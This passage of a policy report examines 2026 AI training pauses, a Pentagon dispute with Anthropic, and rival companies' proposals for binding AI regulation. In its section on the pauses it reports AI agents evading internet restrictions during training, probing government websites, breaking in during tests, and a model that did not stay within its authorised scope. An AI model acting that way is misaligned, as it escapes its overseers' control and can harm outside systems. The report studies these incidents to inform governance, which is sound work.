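If the safeguards really were easy to bypass, acting quickly may have prevented serious attacks. But the government told other developers little about how strong their safeguards had to be. A published standard would have helped them fix similar weaknesses before release.

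### Limits on customers and promises about catastrophic risk

The two disputes affected different kinds of commitment. Usage limits restrict what customers may do with a model, while safety frameworks mainly bind the developer. Anthropic could probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms without changing any capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also left both military limits unchanged when it dropped its pledge to pause.

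The Pentagon dispute therefore provides little evidence about whether regulation weakens promises on catastrophic risk. Anthropic narrowed its military restrictions during the negotiations but kept the last two after the threats became public. No other frontier developer is known to have changed its safety framework because of the dispute. The June suspension did concern catastrophic risk, and that pressure led Anthropic to add safeguards.

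### Why unpredictable penalties discourage public promises

A supplier that rejects a customer's terms normally risks losing the contract. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, even a 10 percent chance of such a penalty costs as much on average as losing the whole contract:

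0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million

Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate in a lawsuit, and within a month Judge Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing. But another developer can't count on getting relief as quickly, particularly after the ruling in Washington. It can calculate California's maximum fine in advance, but it would have to guess what might anger federal officials and how far they would go. It could also get into trouble for being too restrictive or not safe enough, since officials objected to Anthropic's restrictions in February and to weaknesses in its safeguards in June.

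Refusing publicly may add to a developer's risk. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to deter other AI companies and defence contractors. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. If Lin is right, a cautious developer would keep its limits in private contracts, where outsiders can't hold it to them. But if keeping quiet offers no protection, as the government's reply implies, the developer has a reason to drop the limits altogether.

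Keeping a promise under the same pressure can make it more believable. Anthropic refused its customer's explicit demand despite a threat to much of its business. That is good evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, whereas refusing a use that no customer wanted would have shown little. The publicity may also have helped the company, and government lawyers pointed to its revenue growth in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then.

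This credibility doesn't automatically extend to Anthropic's other promises, since the company dropped its pledge to pause in the same week. It also doesn't mean the military observed the two limits, because Anthropic had no way to check.

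## The training pauses of 2026 and the companies' proposals for binding rules

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Over the following months Anthropic and OpenAI chose to stop training runs and hold back models, although no law required them to. On 30 November the heads of both companies argued that the whole industry needed limits, and Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress to write them into law.

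### What the companies held back

A developer can pause training at different stages. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, is when a model gets its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practises tasks in artificial environments.

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces OpenAI's wider pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably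 stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's November measures. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the exceptions to them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports the hold on new releases, which is to last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

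| Announced | What the company held back | Trigger | Exceptions | Possible outside check | Ended by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | The Hugging Face intrusion | Other kinds of training, though the largest planned run was also on hold | None known | Yes; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
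| 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and external cyber tests | Probably its own models' break-ins during tests | Lower-risk environments | None known | Probably, given the stated length |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that evaded internet restrictions, or earlier probing of government sites | Less capable models | None known | Unclear; no known end date |
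| 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | The hold concerned release, not all internal use | The public can see whether the model comes out | No known release |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A stricter internal standard for security and alignment | Smaller research projects | Embedded evaluators, if they have access | No; due to start in January |
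| 30 November | Anthropic: use of a new frontier model to help build its successors, for 14 days after training | Worry about AI speeding up AI research | Safety and security research | Embedded evaluators, if they have access | No; a trial |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Models already released | The public | No |

Anthropic had new products to sell during the release hold, so the hold cost it less. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

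The training delay is harder to check. An outsider would have to know both that no pretraining took place and that Anthropic had really planned to begin in November. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has since begun working with some. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. No evaluator is known to have confirmed any of these pauses.

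OpenAI's decisions to restart training are subject to formal oversight. According to Not For Private Gain, the commitments that attorneys general secured from OpenAI cover these decisions, including how quickly the company resumes training after a partial fix. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is ultimately accountable for them.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, it would lose almost half that lead by pausing. Against Chinese developers, whom he puts six to twelve months behind, it would lose between an eighth and a quarter. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes a note in which Amodei acknowledges that the real loss is smaller because research continues during the pause.

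### Why they stopped

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses fairly well, since each pause followed one within weeks. The company's own framework may also have contributed. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

Anthropic denies that an incident caused its November delay. It also denies that there was "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred", in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The denial is probably true, because it is specific and Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days earlier, so misleading its new shareholders could have been expensive. But it concerns only the immediate cause. In September, Amodei had given two reasons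 to slow down. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI. The other was the Hugging Face intrusion, and he wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. An incident at a competitor therefore helped to change Anthropic's policy, even if no new incident determined the timing of the delay.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require the delay, because the company had not declared that its threshold for automating research had been crossed. Amodei says the company "recently decided" on the stricter standard.

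In July more than 1,300 people working at frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. They did not ask their own employers to pause, but two months later Amodei also used the word "pace" for his plan. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary hostile to AI regulation, says that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly supported his warning the next day. Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September.

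Amodei explains why staff have this influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. A pause could help Anthropic hire researchers and keep those who might otherwise leave over safety, which would offset part of the pause's cost.

Fear of regulation is plausible but harder to show. The second essay appeared five weeks before a Democratic Congress was due to take over, and it also outlines legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, so the companies had a reason to offer something milder. But in June, before the July intrusion and well before the election, Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly for AI.

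There is little sign that investors demanded a pause. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its listing on 19 November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against profit. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day it announced the delay, so investors evidently tolerated it, though they might react differently to a year-long delay. Anthropic also already had its new capital when the public learned of the delay.

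Amodei says Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from work such as pretraining to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. A company seeking only good publicity could have announced a delay without giving up this much research capacity. Evaluators can also check these changes more concretely than an abandoned start date.

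### What the companies want governments to require

Amodei's five principles apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models and could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society were unacceptable.
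3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with access close to an employee's would check safety practices from inside, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff.
4. **A waiting period.** For about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the period.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** An agency could block training or deployment if a model passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

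The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Its effect depends heavily on the length of the wait. If a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, each model could help with research on its successor for 106 of those days under Anthropic's 14-day wait, but for only 30 under a 90-day wait. Older models could keep helping throughout, so research would slow down but not stop.

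For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He prefers capability thresholds, which an agency would set. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that setting them would be the hardest part.

Amodei's proposal is stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had shared with members of Congress, under which only a judge could halt a model. He now wants agencies to be able to block models through clear procedures, and federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". After the draft leaked in October, a senior Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise how it treats state laws, UA.News reports, citing Semafor. The revised bill will be better evidence than Amodei's essay of what Anthropic wants, because legislators can copy the bill's wording.

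Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would first have to show that it had sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the plan.

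OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One model might split a text into 100 tokens and give each a probability of 1/4, while another splits the same text into 200 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole text the same probability, because (1/4)^100 = (1/2)^200, yet their perplexities are 4 and 2. A regulator would therefore have to prescribe the text and the method of counting. Even then, a model can gain dangerous abilities from later training without getting better at predicting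 ordinary text.

Altman and Brockman also don't say who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them. In an older essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI suggested independent review before training and public standards for when to stop a run. It has since called for mandatory national rules, and it wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has not addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

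Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to this body that it had met the requirements. Established audit firms would also check each developer every year. At first they would mainly check whether it had followed its own process, which, like the Illinois audits, would favour companies with modest promises.

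Meta rejects review before release. In *The Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff to help. Officials would get access earlier than under most testing schemes, but they would have no way to act on a bad result. In 2023, Microsoft proposed requiring licences for both advanced models and the data centres that train them, though this may not reflect its current view.

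| Company | Who would check | Power to stop a release | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Yes | Covered, with a power to block |
| OpenAI | CAISI and independent auditors | Not addressed | Thresholds, but no named enforcer |
| Google | The developer, an industry-funded body and audit firms | No discretionary power | Main check comes before release |
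| Meta | Government staff with early access | No | Access during training, but no power to block |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing agency | Yes, by refusing a licence | Licences for data centres |

Each proposal suits the company that makes it. Anthropic already does some of what its proposal would require, Google would still decide whether to release its models, and Meta would avoid delays.

### Whether such rules would protect incumbents

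Critics call this regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of it in 2025. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that regulation suited to companies with many lawyers lets those companies write the rules and shut others out.

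Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a more specific complaint. Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting such models, although Google, Meta, Microsoft and later OpenAI did. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues that two measures Amodei supports, mandatory testing and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers), could severely restrict open models. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought to ban open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

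On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Center for AI Safety announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a partisan attack on the signatories, points out that several of them want much stricter limits than Anthropic does. Their support for the statement therefore shows that they distrust Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that the company's proposed rules would be too strict.

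Malone News gives a historical example of how regulatory capture can work. The big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 because it helped them export, and then made sure taxpayers funded the inspectors. Smaller packers had to meet the same requirements. The effect of AI rules on competition also depends on who has to comply and who pays.

#### Provisions that raise rivals' costs

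Risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, so they take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If they cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a developer with $500 million would spend 4 percent.

The revenue and research-spending thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill would exempt most start-ups from this burden, including the typical company that builds products on someone else's model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi notes that full licensing under the FRONTIER Act would also apply only above very large revenue and spending thresholds. However, a company that grew past the thresholds would suddenly face the full burden. One critic of the FRONTIER Act also worried that a regulator could later lower its thresholds.

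Thresholds also do little for open models from large developers. If a regulator demands safeguards that users can't remove, a developer may be unable to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. Small companies that rely on those weights would be hurt even though the law exempted them. But thezvi argues that no law can both allow every open release and prevent catastrophic misuse. The regulator would have to restrict some dangerous models, and the companies proposing the rules, which mostly sell access to closed models, would benefit.

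Limits on distillation help Anthropic most directly, because they would make it harder for competitors to copy Claude's abilities cheaply. Amodei says these limits and tighter controls on chip exports are needed to keep China behind. That may be a good reason, but the limits would still protect Anthropic's product.

#### Provisions that fall mainly on the proposers

The waiting period would mostly slow the leaders. In Anthropic's trial, it applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a competitor catching up to an older level of capability could keep using its newest model. Embedded evaluators and powers to block training would also affect companies like Anthropic and OpenAI first.

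Amodei's position on liability also fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for immunity in return for compliance and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Anthropic's draft bill did include some preemption of state law, so critics have a better case against the draft than against the essay.

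The economist Alex Tabarrok answers the critics differently, arguing that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. The essays were public, but Anthropic had circulated its draft privately, and the public saw it only because of a leak.

Anthropic's proposals could therefore strengthen its position against open and Chinese developers while weakening its lead over American rivals with closed models. Congress could reduce the first effect by deciding on distillation separately from safety testing and exempting open models that test well below the danger thresholds.

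Other critics think the proposals would restrain Anthropic too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar responded to Amodei that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much, since a company could satisfy a duty to assess risks with a document that reveals little.

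### Why the companies say voluntary restraint cannot last

Grande (2026) observed that both companies used their pauses to argue for stricter rules. OpenAI says it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

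Amodei argues for law more explicitly. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's withdrawal of its own pledge to pause supports his argument.

Google's behaviour also supports him. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back.

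The companies could try to agree on a common pace without Congress, but Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A statute could avoid that problem by setting the same waiting period for everyone.

The pauses show that developers can stop for a few weeks without a law, but not that a developer would stop for many months or stay paused while a rival took its customers. The waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out.
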